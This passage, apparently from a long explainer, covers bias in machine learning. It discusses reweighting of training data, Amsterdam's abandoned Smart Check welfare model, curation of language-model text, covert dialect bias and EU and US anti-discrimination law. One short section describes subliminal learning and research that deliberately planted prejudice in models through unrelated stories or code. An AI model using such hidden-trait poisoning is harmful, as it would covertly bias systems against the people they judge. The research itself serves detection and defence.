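Both groups now have a weighted hiring rate of 40%. The formula assumes that the employer should have hired men and women from this pool at the same rate, and that 40% was the right rate overall. It counts the ten successful women twice but does not identify the women whom the employer wrongly rejected. If managers hired only women without children, the weighted records still contain no mothers who got the job.

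Reweighting is practical because it works with many kinds of model and requires the protected trait only during training, not when the model scores new applicants. The law may restrict using the trait at either stage. Kamiran and Calders also tested a variant that duplicates or drops borderline records instead of weighting them. On the US income data, this variant cut a decision tree's gap from 16.5 points to 3.3, while accuracy fell from 86.1% to 84.3%.

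Reweighting can do harm if the groups really differ. Ionescu, Hernandez and colleagues (2026), in *Reweighting is not Harmless*, simulated patients with accurate labels, where 13.5% of one group and 10% of the other had a condition. Reweighting corrects for this difference as if it were bias, by giving less weight to the first group's cases. When that group made up a fifth of the patients, the share of its cases that the model missed rose by 6 percentage points, or about 82 more missed cases per 10,000 members of the group.

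The gap between the groups' miss rates shrank, but about three-quarters of the reduction came from missing more cases in the group with more illness. Overall accuracy hardly changed.

Reweighting can help if the labels are wrong. Ionescu and colleagues give the example of postpartum depression, which doctors may record less often in minority women because they screen fewer of these women. The group then looks healthier than it is, and reweighting gives more weight to the cases that doctors did record. To know whether reweighting will help or harm, a developer has to know whether the difference in the records is real, and cannot determine this from the diagnoses alone.

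### When correcting the data makes a model more accurate

The best argument for curation is that biased labels are often wrong as well as unfair, so correcting them can improve accuracy. *Recovering from Biased Data* (Blum and Stangl, 2019) gives conditions under which this happens.

Suppose 1,000 men and 1,000 women apply for jobs, and 400 of each are qualified to do them well. The application forms show who is qualified, but managers reject 60% of the qualified women at random. The records therefore list 160 qualified women as hired and 240 as rejected. Because most qualified women are labelled "rejected", a model that minimises errors on these records rejects every woman.

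The developer can correct this by giving each hired woman a weight of 3.5, which raises the women's weighted hiring rate to the men's 40%. The 160 hires now count as 560, which outweighs the 240 rejections, so the model accepts qualified women.

| Model | Women accepted | Agreement with past decisions about women | Correct about which women would do well |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without weights | 0 | 84% | 60% |
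| With weights | 400 | 76% | 100% |

Measured against the records, the correction costs 8 points of accuracy. Measured against how the women would have performed, it gains 40.

The common claim that fairness reduces accuracy often rests on the first kind of measurement. Kamiran and Calders prove, for example, that a model's predictions must differ from at least 20 of the 100 labels to remove the 40-point gap in the records of 50 men and 50 women without changing the total number of hires. Those differences are mistakes only if the labels were right. They acknowledge that insisting on high accuracy is debatable when the labels come from a biased process.

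Blum and Stangl's proof has demanding conditions. The two groups must contain the same share of suitable people, and the best possible model must make errors at the same rate in both. The bias must also affect suitable members of the disadvantaged group at random. If managers had mostly rejected women with children, the 160 hires would not represent the other 240. The proof also assumes unlimited data.

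Even under these conditions, reweighting can fail when records are both missing and mislabelled. Suppose 200 of 800 women are qualified, managers wrongly reject half of them, and the employer loses two-thirds of the files on the 600 unqualified women. The remaining files show 100 hires among 400 women, or 25%. If the men's rate is also 25%, reweighting changes nothing, even though half of the qualified women have the wrong label.

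A training rule called *equal opportunity* can handle both problems. It requires the model to accept the same share of recorded hires from each group, so the model cannot reject every woman without also rejecting the men whom the employer hired. Blum and Stangl prove that, under their assumptions, this rule recovers the most accurate model if the disadvantaged group makes up at most a third of the population and that model is wrong less than a quarter of the time. *How Far Can Fairness Constraints Help Recover From Biased Data?* (Sharma, 2023) extends the result to any distribution of data if the bias meets certain conditions and the most accurate available model is fair and robust.

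### Amsterdam's Smart Check

Amsterdam tested reweighting unusually carefully. In 2019 the city began designing Smart Check, a model to decide which welfare applications its investigators should examine. Investigators can demand bank records, summon applicants to city hall and visit their homes. In more than half of these investigations they find no wrongdoing, according to the Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam's High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025). The city wanted to investigate fewer people, find more errors and treat groups fairly. It also wanted to avoid a repeat of the childcare benefits scandal, in which Dutch authorities used an algorithm and wrongly accused nearly 35,000 parents of fraud.

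The city trained the model on 3,400 past investigations. The model used 15 facts about each applicant, such as assets, previous benefits and the number of registered addresses. It did not use sex, nationality or age, and the developers tried to avoid proxies such as postcodes. The label recorded whether an application had been "investigation worthy", a term the city admitted was open to interpretation.

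The first tests, in 2022, showed that leaving out these traits was not enough. Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm* gives four measures of how the original model treated Dutch and non-Dutch applicants.

| Measure | Non-Dutch | Dutch |
|---|---|---|
| Share of the group flagged | 53.0% | 34.6% |
| Share of the group wrongly flagged | 17.7% | 13.7% |
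| Share wrongly flagged among those not worth investigating | 43.9% | 25.9% |
| Share of flags that were wrong | 33.3% | 39.6% |

The first three measures suggest bias against non-Dutch applicants, and the last suggests bias against Dutch ones. The city chose the second measure because it wanted to spread the burden of needless investigations evenly. By that measure, the model wrongly flagged non-Dutch applicants about 30% more often than Dutch ones, men 14% more often than women, and people with a non-Western nationality almost twice as often as people with a Western one.

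These figures also imply that the model amplified a disparity. From them we can calculate that about 60% of the non-Dutch applicants and 47% of the Dutch ones had the label "investigation worthy". The gap therefore grew from 12.7 points in the labels to 18.5 points in the model's flags. The city also tested its caseworkers and found that they were more likely to wrongly flag women and Dutch nationals, so the model's bias did not match theirs.

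The city then reweighted the training data, giving more weight to Western nationals whose applications had needed investigation and to non-Western nationals whose applications had not, and less weight to the other two combinations. In the city's tests, the model now wrongly flagged almost the same share of each group and was 20% more accurate than caseworkers.

The correction covered only nationality. Lighthouse Reports found that it widened the gap between full-time parents and other people, and the gap between Dutch and non-Dutch applicants in the share of flags that were wrong. Hans de Zwart, a digital-rights advocate who advised the city informally, warned that a model could treat migrants fairly on average but still discriminate against migrant women. In March 2022, the Participation Council, a committee representing welfare recipients, had already asked the city to stop. It argued that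 the system was disproportionate because only about 3% of applications were fraudulent.

### What the live pilot found

In 2023 the city ran nearly 1,600 real applications through the reweighted model. Lighthouse Reports says the pilot ran from June to August, while the city's own description, *Researchworthiness* in the Algorithm Register, gives April to July. The model led to more investigations instead of fewer, and it was no better than caseworkers at finding applications that needed one. The bias had also reversed, with the model now wrongly flagging Dutch nationals more often than other people, and women 22% more often than men.

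Lighthouse Reports suggests that the extra investigations happened because the threshold was too low. More than half of the training records were labelled "investigation worthy", but caseworkers had flagged only about 7% of people. A threshold that suited the training records was therefore too easy to reach in practice, and the city could have raised it.

The reversal is harder to explain. The reweighting may have overcorrected for nationality, but that alone would not explain why the bias between men and women also reversed. The new applicants may have differed from the people in the training records. Chance may have contributed, since there were few applications in each group. City employees decided which flags were wrong, so any bias they had would also have affected the results.

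The audit was also limited by privacy law, which prevented Lighthouse Reports from seeing individual records, so the city ran the tests and returned totals. When the city repeated some of its earlier analysis, the results also did not match exactly.

In late November 2023 Rutger Groot Wassink, the official in charge of social affairs, announced he was stopping the pilot. He later said he would have found it very difficult to justify an algorithm with "enormous bias". Paul de Koning, who managed the pilot, had wanted about 12 more months of testing but accepted that the city could not definitely say the model did not discriminate. The city estimated it had spent about €500,000, plus €35,000 on a contract with the consulting firm Deloitte.

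Amsterdam then returned to using caseworkers, although its own tests had found them biased against women and Dutch nationals. The pilot shows that reweighting did not produce a reliably fair model, but it does not show that applicants are better off without one. In its Algorithm Register entry, last changed in September 2025, the city lists Smart Check as out of use. It still states there that Smart Check treats groups more equally than the existing process on almost all sensitive characteristics, a claim based on tests that the pilot contradicted.

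### Unknown outcomes and changing applicants

Amsterdam could check whether a flag was right. A lender cannot check whether the people it refused would have repaid, and their absence from the records can make reweighting adjust in the wrong direction. Suppose the invented bank's officers demanded more of minority applicants, and as a result 90 of 100 minority borrowers repaid, compared with 80 of 100 majority borrowers. The bank's records would then show the bias reversal that Rambachan and Roth described.

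Reweighting treats the difference as unfair to the majority. It gives each minority default a weight of 1.5 and each majority default a weight of 0.75, so a default by a member of the group that faced discrimination counts twice as much as a default by anyone else.

*Long-term Fairness with Selective Labels* (2026) proves that naive solutions do not guarantee fairness when an institution sees outcomes only for the people it accepts. Its alternative predicts the missing outcomes and accounts for the confidence in those predictions. In partly artificial tests, this did about as well as a system given every true outcome. But such predictions are likely to be least reliable for the kinds of people a lender has always refused, since the records contain no similar borrowers.

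Curation also fits a model to one set of people at one time. The weights in the hiring example equalised the rates for 100 past applicants. If the employer starts advertising at different colleges, its next applicants may have different qualifications, and the old weights cannot ensure fair or accurate decisions about them. In Amsterdam, the populations differed from the start, because the training records covered people the city had chosen to investigate, while the pilot covered everyone who applied.

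Random checks would help with both problems. If the bank lent to a small random sample of the applicants its model would reject, it would learn how often such people repay and whether that rate was changing. The bank would lose money on some of those loans. A welfare office could similarly investigate a random sample of people its model does not flag, but this would add to the needless investigations that Amsterdam was trying to reduce.

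## Can curation remove bias from language models?

A language model learns from too much text for anyone to read in full, unlike a bank's lending records, which the bank can check row by row. Meta trained Llama 3 on about 15 trillion tokens (words or parts of words), whereas a 13-year-old may have encountered about 100 million words, as Trhlik, Caines and Buttery point out in *Bias Dynamics in BabyLMs* (2026).

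Bias is also harder to locate in text than in loan records. An unfair loan decision has its own row, but a sentence such as "The nurse said she was tired" is harmless by itself, and deleting it would not remove a model's bias. The model links nurses with women because its training text contains many thousands of such sentences and far fewer about male nurses.

Yahia, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing LLM Bias across Training*, measured this link between word counts and bias. For pairs of words in the training text, they calculated:

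PMI = log (how often the words occur together / how often they would by chance)

If "nurse" and "she" appear together three times as often as chance would predict, their pointwise mutual information (PMI) is positive. Yahia and colleagues gave models pairs of sentences such as "Italy is known for being full of lazy people" and the same sentence with "diligent". The models' bias toward the stereotyped version tended to be stronger where the training text favoured its wording. This correlation was absent before training and significant by step 2,000 in both models they tracked. It held after they controlled for word frequency and sentence length, but it does not show how much of the bias would disappear if the word co-occurrence counts changed.

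Clean text in this first stage of training, called *pretraining*, would not by itself determine how a chatbot behaves, because the later stages, called *post-training*, also shape its answers.

### Filtering, swapping and rewriting

Developers can curate training data by filtering out unwanted text, balancing the groups mentioned, rewriting passages, or adding text written by another model. Testing any of these methods properly means training a model from scratch, which takes more than 500 hours of processor time even for BERT, a small language model from 2018. Trhlik and colleagues cut this to about 30 hours by training a similar model on 100 million words, including children's books, subtitles and Wikipedia. They measured bias with CrowS-Pairs and StereoSet, two tests built from sentence pairs like the one about Italy. A model with no overall preference for stereotypes scores 50%.

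| Change to the training text | Effect on bias | Effect on language ability |
|---|---|---|
| Add a gender-swapped copy of each sentence with a gendered word | Clear fall | Slower progress, ending near the original |
| Add copies of as many random sentences | Small fall | Same loss as with swapped copies |
| Delete all toxic sentences | Significant fall | Slight loss |
| Delete as many non-toxic sentences | Smaller fall or none | Same loss as with toxic sentences |
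| Have Llama 3.3 rewrite the toxic sentences | Small fall | Slight gain |
| Randomly swap references to race and gender | Larger fall than with swapped copies | Slight gain |

The control runs matter because better language models tend to score as more biased. Across 16 standard models, the correlation between ability and bias was 0.75. A model could therefore look fairer just because the curation had damaged it. Deleting non-toxic sentences did the same damage as deleting toxic ones without reducing bias as much, so the toxic sentences, though only 3.4% of the collection, must have contributed to the bias.

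Rewriting those sentences did surprisingly little. Trhlik and colleagues suggest that Llama may have introduced its own style and biases into the text. Xiang, writing mainly about images, sees a similar weakness in synthetic data and compares generating it to asking an artist to draw all of humankind. The figures might vary in skin tone but share the same body type, clothes and middle-class American surroundings. Synthetic data gives developers more control than real data does, but only over the differences that someone thought to specify.

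These are the most encouraging results for curation, and the controls make them more convincing than most. But the models fill in missing words instead of writing text, and they are too weak to be tested on realistic decisions. Scores on sentence pairs are only loosely related to how a model treats people in practice. Trhlik and colleagues recommend that developers use their small models to find promising methods, then check those methods on larger models.

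### Changing the sources of a larger model

Yahia and colleagues compared 25 models with a billion parameters each, which another project had trained on different mixtures of text. Removing Reddit posts brought the gender scores closer to 50% on both tests but moved the race scores in opposite directions. Keeping only the 10% of documents that a filter rated highest in quality raised the CrowS-Pairs score by 3.7 points in one collection and lowered it by 1.9 in another. When they varied the proportions of two collections, the StereoSet score ranged from 61.0% to 63.5%, and a mixture scored higher than either collection alone.

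Some of these differences may be chance. Yahia and colleagues also examined ten smaller models trained on the same text with different random starting points. Their overall scores had a standard deviation of 1.2 points on CrowS-Pairs and 0.8 on StereoSet, and their scores for stereotypes about physical appearance spanned 19 points. Each of the 25 larger models came from a single training run. Yahia and colleagues found that removing any source from a collection called Dolma increased bias about appearance, but they compared every removal with the same original run. If that run happened to score low, all the others would look more biased.

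None of the 25 mixtures was designed to remove stereotypes, so the study provides little evidence about curation that aims to do so. It does show that developers cannot assume that higher-quality text, or text without Reddit, will produce a fairer model.

### What goes wrong when software swaps groups

Swapping "he" for "she" is easy, but other swaps often produce nonsense. A program that replaces "Christians" with "Hindus" will produce the claim that Hindus celebrate Easter. *Textual Data Bias Detection and Mitigation* (Görge, Gannamaneni and colleagues, 2025) compared simple word-swapping with a version that uses a language model to check each sentence for grammar and sense. One person judged 100 sentences for each trait and method.

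| Trait | Correct decisions, simple swaps | Correct decisions, checked swaps | Imbalance removed, simple swaps | Imbalance removed, checked swaps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gender | 40% | 77% | 44% | 63% |
| Age | 23% | 78% | 85% | 6% |
| Religion | 6% | 46% | 47% | 7% |

For age and religion, the checks rejected so many swaps that the imbalance hardly changed. People usually mention someone's religion only when it is relevant, so few sentences still make sense with a different religion.

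Görge and colleagues then removed strong stereotypes from a text collection, balanced its references to men and women, and used it to train three existing models further. Before this training, Llama 3.1, the largest, assigned a higher probability to the stereotyped sentence in 64.1% of CrowS-Pairs examples. That share fell to 62.5% after training on the version with checked gender swaps, but it fell further, to 60.3%, after training on similar text without any debiasing. Many earlier studies compared debiased models only with the original model, so the improvements they attributed to curation may have come from ordinary further training.

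Görge and colleagues got a clearer result from a more specific test, in which the models completed sentences about stereotypically male and female jobs. They measured the imbalance between men and women, where 0 means none. Llama's imbalance fell from 0.29 to 0.03 for male jobs but rose from 0.21 to 0.24 for female jobs, although ordinary further training had reduced the latter to 0.10. The swaps had only added sentences about women, who were underrepresented in the text, so the text gained examples of female engineers but not of male nurses.

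### Whose writing the filters remove

Filters can also make the text less representative. In 2021 Jesse Dodge and colleagues found that lists of banned words removed harmless writing by or about queer people and sex educators. Stranisci, Pranav and colleagues, who recount this finding in *Epistemic Injustice in Language Models* (2026), tested four filters on web text and found that the problem persists. Among sentences that at least one filter had flagged, a widely used list of sexual words caught 77% of those mentioning transgender people and 49% of those mentioning cisgender people. It caught 61% of those mentioning women and 47% of those mentioning men. It also caught 99% of those mentioning Central Americans, while two filters that use trained classifiers flagged 8% and 0.4% of the same sentences.

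These percentages leave out sentences that no filter flagged, so they don't show what share of all writing about each group a developer would lose. Two linguistics students reviewed 500 sentences and would have kept 88.5% of those the filters flagged. That figure probably overstates the filters' error rate, because the sample deliberately included many sentences on which the automated systems disagreed.

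Training data can mention a group often but contain little writing by its members. *Dialect vs Demographics* (2026) reports that African American English makes up as little as 0.007% to 0.18% of documents in major training collections, and that filters remove a disproportionate amount of it. A model trained on the remaining text may learn about the dialect partly from people who mock it.

### What later training changes

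The position paper discussed earlier found no studies that tracked data imbalances through every stage of training. Yahia and colleagues have since done part of this by testing more than 780 saved versions of models. In a one-billion-parameter OLMo 2 model, bias rose most sharply during the first 7% of pretraining, as the model was learning basic language skills. It then stayed roughly level, and post-training changed it only slightly.

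They also looked for the bias inside the models by adding noise to the representation of the group word, such as "Italy", which weakened the model's preference for the stereotype. They then restored one internal state at a time to see which ones brought the preference back. States copied from a model before post-training restored the preference about as well as the post-trained model's own states, and the reverse was also true. Post-training therefore seems to leave the original associations largely in place, at least in the small models they examined this way.

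Yet post-training can greatly change what a model writes. In *Analyzing Occupational Gender Bias across the LLM Training Lifecycle*, Gadhia, Hoyle and Stańczak (2026) asked successive versions of OLMo 3 for stories about workers in 15 occupations without specifying the workers' gender. The last column below shows what the odds would mean if the original model had chosen a woman half the time.

| Version | Odds of choosing a woman, relative to the original model | Share of women, if the original share was 50% |
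|---|---|---|
| After training on example answers | 2.31 times | 70% |
| After training on pairs of better and worse answers | 2.77 times | 73% |
| After training on tasks with checkable answers | 3.14 times | 76% |

The models chose women more often than expected from American employment figures, except in the most male-dominated occupations. The example answers do not explain this, because they contained only 7.7% more female words than male ones, and most of the 15 occupations appeared in them mainly with men.

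Part of the first increase may come from the prompts, because the original model had to continue a first-person description while the later versions received an instruction. This difference in prompts can't explain the later increases. Gadhia and colleagues did not analyse the data used in the last two stages, so the bias could still come from that data.

After post-training, the stories featured more women but did not treat men and women equally. When the prompt stated the worker's sex, stories about men became considerably more varied, while stories about women gained much less variety. The original model's stereotypes about which jobs suit women also persisted, even though women appeared more often overall.

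### Bias that appears only in indirect tests

A language model's bias is *overt* if it appears when someone names a group and asks about it, and *covert* if it appears when the model has to infer the group or make an association. In *AI generates covertly racist decisions about people based on their dialect*, Hofmann, Kalluri and colleagues (2024) tested for covert bias by adapting a method from linguistics in which listeners judge a speaker by a recording. They gave 12 versions of five language models short texts in African American English or standard American English, and asked about the writer without mentioning race. Some of the texts came in pairs with the same meaning, such as one that began "I be so happy when I wake up from a bad dream" and another that began "I am so happy".

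The models associated the dialect with words such as "lazy", "stupid" and "ignorant". These associations most resembled the stereotypes that Americans reported about Black people in 1933, but were more negative than those stereotypes. In an imaginary trial where one text was the only evidence, the models convicted 68.7% of defendants who used the dialect and 62.1% of those who used standard English. For defendants who had committed murder, they chose the death penalty for 27.7% of dialect users and 22.8% of standard English users. No court would decide a case this way, so the percentages are evidence of prejudice in the models, not a forecast of verdicts.

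When Hofmann and colleagues asked GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 directly about African Americans, the models gave only positive descriptions. To test the effect of human feedback, the researchers compared GPT-3.5 with its predecessor GPT-3, which OpenAI had trained without such feedback. On a scale from −2 to 2, the average favourability of the overt stereotypes rose from 0.22 in GPT-3 to 1.05 in GPT-3.5. The average for the covert stereotypes went from −1.15 to −1.03, a difference that was not statistically significant.

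Hofmann and colleagues suggest that filters and human feedback remove open racism because people recognise it, but that nothing in the usual process deals with prejudice about dialect. Deleting every slur from the training text would leave most of that prejudice in place.

Bai and colleagues found a similar split in 2025 with two other tests. One adapts the Implicit Association Test by asking a model to assign words, such as terms for home and work, to one of two names. The other asks it to make a decision about two people, such as which of them should get which job. The tests revealed widespread bias across eight models trained to avoid prejudice, on 21 stereotypes involving race, gender, religion and health. The test of Straattaal described earlier suggests that such associations persist in newer models, including GPT-5.1.

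In 2019 Hila Gonen and Yoav Goldberg showed that methods for debiasing word embeddings mostly hid the bias. A developer could make "nurse" equally close to "he" and "she", but "nurse" would still be close to other jobs associated with women, so a program could recover the stereotype from those words.

*Side-by-side Comparison Amplifies Dialect Bias in Language Models* (Kondapally, Smerdon and colleagues, 2026) repeated the dialect test on three models from 2024: Llama 3.1, DeepSeek-V3 and a small version of GPT-4. The models rated 2,019 pairs of tweets for 12 traits, such as intelligence and rudeness. All three favoured standard English. The differences were often small when a model rated one tweet at a time, but grew when it was given both together, by an average of 52% for DeepSeek-V3. An employer who uses a model to rank applicants against one another may therefore get more bias than a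 test of single applications would reveal.

Kondapally and colleagues also found that naming the dialect often increased the bias, and concluded that overt bias remains a serious problem. But their prompts named a dialect, whereas Hofmann and colleagues asked about African Americans, so both results can be right. Some of the traits are also poor evidence of racial prejudice, because a model that rates informal spelling as less "sophisticated" may be judging the tweet's style.

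Kondapally and colleagues further trained Llama 3.1 to give both tweets in a pair the score it had originally given the standard English one. The gap in scores shrank for about half of the traits and widened for others. The results were less consistent when the model received the tweets together.

### Three arguments against relying on cleaner data

In *Language Models Embody and Amplify Human Cognitive Distortions* (July 2026), Marin-Llobet, Lehr and Banaji argue that models exaggerate the bias in their training data, develop new biases, and become more biased with each generation. They think cleaner data is valuable but, because models add bias of their own, "unlikely to be sufficient".

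The argument from exaggeration has mixed support. Most studies of language models compare the output with people's answers or employment figures, because companies keep their training text secret. *How far can bias go?* (2024) is an exception, tracing gender bias from the Dolma collection to the OLMo models trained on it. According to Gadhia and colleagues, it found that the original model amplified the bias in the text. Marin-Llobet and colleagues also cite research on image generators, but Seshadri and colleagues showed that much of the apparent amplification there can come from mismatched prompts.

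Curation may still be useful even if models do exaggerate bias. Hall and colleagues found no amplification when their data was balanced. If a model doubles any gap in its data, halving that gap also halves the gap in its output. Exaggeration means that developers have to remove more bias from the data, which may be impractical but is possible in principle.

New biases are a stronger objection to curation, because there is no biased text to remove. The clearest example is the bias involving invented villages in Wu and colleagues' hiring game. Marin-Llobet and colleagues add that language models prefer text written by language models to text written by people. OLMo 3's growing preference for female characters might be another example, though data from later training stages could still explain it.

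Whether models are getting more biased depends on the test. Hofmann and colleagues found that larger models had more covert prejudice but less overt prejudice, and the newer models in Wu and colleagues' game segregated the villages more. But successive models differ in size, data and post-training at once. Some of the increase may also come from better understanding, since a model that cannot recognise a dialect cannot apply a stereotype to its speakers. More importantly, a rising trend shows that current methods are failing, but not what would happen if developers curated their data more carefully.

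Marin-Llobet and colleagues propose a public register of biases in AI models, based on independent tests for overt and covert bias. They also suggest a tax on biased models and standards that tighten over time, like those for refrigerators. They want auditors to have access to model versions saved at each stage of training, to separate the effects of data from those of later training. Lehr owns shares in Cangrade, which works on debiasing machine learning models but does not build language models.

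### When the bias reverses

Some biases have changed direction. Amazon's abandoned tool marked down résumés that mentioned women's activities. According to Gadhia and colleagues, a 2024 test by Ze Wang and colleagues found that commercial language models consistently favoured women when ranking résumés across several industries. Gadhia's team takes this as a sign that post-training can overcompensate.

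The models' preference for women's résumés is hard to reconcile with the idea that models simply pass on or exaggerate past discrimination. It fits better with the distinction between overt and covert bias. A woman's name on a résumé is an obvious cue, and developers have trained models to handle it carefully. Dialect is less obvious, and the models Hofmann and colleagues tested matched speakers of African American English with less prestigious jobs. An employer could therefore find that the same model favours women and penalises applicants who write in that dialect. But the résumé results come from finished commercial models, so they cannot show which stage of training caused the preference.

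A preference for women is still unequal treatment, and a developer who tested only for bias against them would miss it. *WarBias* (2026) shows that a correction can easily go too far. It tested *unlearning*, further training to make a model less likely to produce certain content, on stereotypes about veterans and people displaced by war. Unlearning reduced the preference for stereotypes in 46 of 48 cases, including for claims not in the training examples. In most of the Ukrainian cases, however, the models then chose the stereotype only 20% to 35% of the time, so they now preferred its opposite.

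### Traits hidden in unrelated text

Curation assumes that someone could recognise the harmful text, at least in principle. This assumption fails in *subliminal learning*, described by Alex Cloud and colleagues in 2025, in which one model picks up another's traits from data that seem unrelated to them. In their best-known example, they instructed a model to love owls and had it write lists of numbers. They then trained a second copy of the original model on those numbers, and it named owls as its favourite animal far more often than before.

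This probably happens because the two models start with the same weights. Training the second to produce the first one's numbers moves its weights in a similar direction, so it also acquires unrelated traits. The effect did not appear when the two came from different original models.

Social bias may spread in a similar way. In *Hidden Threat in Synthetic Data* (2026), models gave prejudiced answers about Muslims, homeless people and women after training on stories or computer code that never mentioned the group in question. The researchers were trying to plant the bias, and these answers came from the most biased version of the model for each group.

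Neither experiment shows that ordinary human writing transmits bias in this way, or that such transmission often happens by accident. The risk is greatest when a company trains a model on text written by a closely related model, a convenient way to produce synthetic data. Reading the text would not reveal the bias, so the company would have to test the model that wrote it.

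## What the law requires of biased data and feedback loops

European and American law deal with biased AI at different stages. The EU AI Act of 2024 regulates how companies prepare data and build certain systems before anyone uses them. The United States has no equivalent federal law, so people there mostly use older discrimination laws to challenge decisions that have already harmed them.

### Biased data under the EU AI Act

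The Act's strictest data rules cover *high-risk* systems, which include most software that judges creditworthiness, screens job applicants or decides on welfare benefits. If the invented bank operated in Europe, its model would be high-risk.

The current text on the European Commission's *Article 10* page requires developers of such systems to examine their data for biases that could damage fundamental rights or "lead to discrimination prohibited under Union law", and then to take "appropriate measures to detect, prevent and mitigate" those biases.

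A separate clause requires data to be "relevant, sufficiently representative, and to the best extent possible, free of errors". The bank's archive is complete and accurate, so it would probably pass that test, and only the examination for bias could reveal the officers' double standard.

Two less noticed clauses of Article 10 concern problems that cleaning the data cannot solve. Developers must consider their assumptions about what the data "are supposed to measure and represent", so the bank should ask whether "declined" records an applicant's reliability or an officer's opinion. They must also identify gaps in the data, such as the missing repayment records of people the bank refused. But Article 10 does not limit the size of a disparity or specify how to measure it. "Appropriate" could mean reducing the model's gap to the archive's 20 points or eliminating it.

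Article 10 covers high-risk systems, including those built on a general-purpose language model, but not the model itself. *Gender in a stereo-(gender)typical EU AI law* (Karagianni, 2025) explains that developers of general-purpose models must publish a summary of their training data. This duty does not require them to curate the data.

### The rule on feedback loops

Recital 67, in the Act's preamble, covers both reflection and amplification. It warns that bias may be inherent in data, "especially when historical data is being used", and may "gradually increase and thereby perpetuate and amplify existing discrimination". Recitals help courts interpret a law but do not create duties by themselves.

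The binding rule, in Article 15, covers high-risk systems that "continue to learn" after release. According to the European Commission's *Article 15* page, developers must "eliminate or reduce as far as possible the risk of possibly biased outputs" influencing later inputs, and must address any such feedback loops with "appropriate mitigation measures".

This rule could cover a feedback loop that keeps an old imbalance constant, as when police divide patrols in proportion to past records, because it does not require anyone to show that a disparity is growing. In that respect, the rule is broader than the definition of amplification.

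In another respect it may be too narrow. If the bank freezes its model, collects a year of decisions and trains a replacement on them, it is unclear whether the system "continues to learn". Article 10 should cover some of these cases, since it requires developers to examine training data for bias "especially where data outputs influence inputs for future operations". Neither article deals directly with loan officers who pick up the model's patterns and then supply supposedly independent human decisions.

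The rule is also part of an article on accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. In *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act*, Nolte, Rateike and Finck (2025) interpret robustness as resilience against disruptions to performance and find legal shortcomings in the provisions on robustness. But a feedback loop can amplify bias without disrupting performance, as with Taori and Hashimoto's dog classifier, which became more accurate as its bias grew.

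The Act addresses amplification within a single round of training less specifically than it addresses biased data or feedback loops. If a model widens a 20-point gap to 30 points, the cause may be its approval threshold rather than the data. The developer would then have to address the problem mainly under the Act's general duty to manage risks to fundamental rights.

### Using sensitive data to find bias

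To check for racial bias, a developer usually needs to know people's race, but EU privacy law generally forbids companies to process such information. *Article 4a* of the Act makes an exception for detecting and correcting bias. It covers "special categories" of data, including ethnicity, religion, health and sexual orientation, and sets six conditions:

- Other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would not do the job.
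- The developer limits re-use of the data and protects people's identities, for example with pseudonyms.
- Only authorised people have access.
- Nobody passes the data to other parties or lets them see it.
- The developer deletes the data once it has corrected the bias or the retention period ends, whichever comes first.
- Its records explain why it needed the data.

These conditions protect privacy but make some kinds of checking harder. The ban on access by other parties could obstruct an independent audit. The deletion rule works if a bias stays corrected, but the bias in Amsterdam's welfare model reversed direction when the city tried the model on new applicants. A developer who had already deleted the sensitive data would need to collect it again.

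Sex is not a special category, so developers do not need this exception to test for bias between men and women, although ordinary privacy law still applies. Karagianni argues that the omission creates legal ambiguity that could impede work on gender inequality, but it may make bias testing itself easier.

### Which duties apply in December 2026

Most of the duties described above do not apply yet, because the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed them in July 2026. The rules for high-risk uses such as lending and hiring had been due to apply from 2 August 2026. According to the regulation, late technical standards and late preparation by national authorities led to a burden "heavier than expected".

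| Rule | When it applies |
|---|---|
| Permission to use sensitive data against bias | Already applies |
| Training-data summaries for new general-purpose models | Already applies |
| Articles 10 and 15, for lending, hiring, welfare and similar uses | From 2 December 2027 |
| Articles 10 and 15, for AI in regulated products such as toys and lifts | From 2 August 2028 |
| The same duties, for older high-risk systems meant for public authorities | By 2 August 2030 |

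The Omnibus also moved the exception for sensitive data from Article 10 into the new Article 4a and widened it. Organisations that only use a high-risk system may now rely on the exception, as may developers and users of other AI systems. One example in the preamble is a tool that scores applications for public permits. According to the National Law Review, the EU's data protection authorities asked legislators in January 2026, while the proposal was under discussion, to limit such processing to what is strictly necessary and to keep its scope clear. The final text keeps the words "strictly necessary" and adds that the wider permission "does not create any obligation" to look for bias.

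A European bank may therefore use ethnic data to test its model today, under strict conditions, but the AI Act will not require it to examine its training data until December 2027. For models that private banks put into service before then, the high-risk duties will apply only after "significant changes in their designs". It is uncertain whether retraining on new decisions counts as such a change. If it does not, an older model could keep learning from its own decisions without becoming subject to these duties.

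Ordinary EU law against discrimination applies throughout. It prohibits *indirect discrimination*, in which a neutral practice puts a protected group at a particular disadvantage, unless the practice is an appropriate and necessary way to achieve a legitimate aim.

### Disparate impact in the United States

The closest American equivalent to indirect discrimination is disparate impact. It differs from *disparate treatment*, which usually means intentionally treating people differently because of a protected trait. Cofone and Khern-am-nuai point out that a decision based on a true prediction can still be unlawful under disparate impact. Disparate impact can therefore cover reflection as well as amplification, including cases in which past injustice caused a real difference between groups.

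Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964, the main federal law on job discrimination, sets out three steps:

1. The claimant shows that a particular practice causes a disparity by race, sex or another trait that Title VII protects.
2. The employer can defend the practice by showing that it is "job related" and consistent with "business necessity".
3. The claimant can still win by showing that the employer refused to adopt an alternative that would have served its needs with less discriminatory effect.

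For the first step, guidelines that federal agencies adopted in 1978 generally treat a selection rate below four-fifths of the highest group's rate as evidence of disparate impact. Suppose managers used to accept 60% of men and 50% of women, a ratio of 0.83. If a model trained on their decisions accepts 65% and 45%, the ratio falls to 0.69, and amplification has pushed the employer below the four-fifths threshold. But if the managers had accepted 60% and 40%, a model that copied them exactly would also fall below it. This rule of thumb depends only on the selection rates, so it applies the same way whatever data the model was trained on.

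Amplification can matter at the third step. If a model widens the gap in its training labels, a claimant can argue that a model without the extra disparity would serve the employer equally well. Zhao and colleagues removed almost half of the average amplification from their image model with hardly any loss of performance. A claimant would need similar evidence about the employer's own model.

### What Derek Mobley must prove

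*Mobley v. Workday* tests how these rules apply to a company that supplies hiring software. Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 with anxiety and depression, sued Workday in a federal court in California in 2023. He says he applied for more than 100 jobs through its platform and every employer rejected him. One rejection arrived at 1:50 in the morning, less than an hour after he applied.

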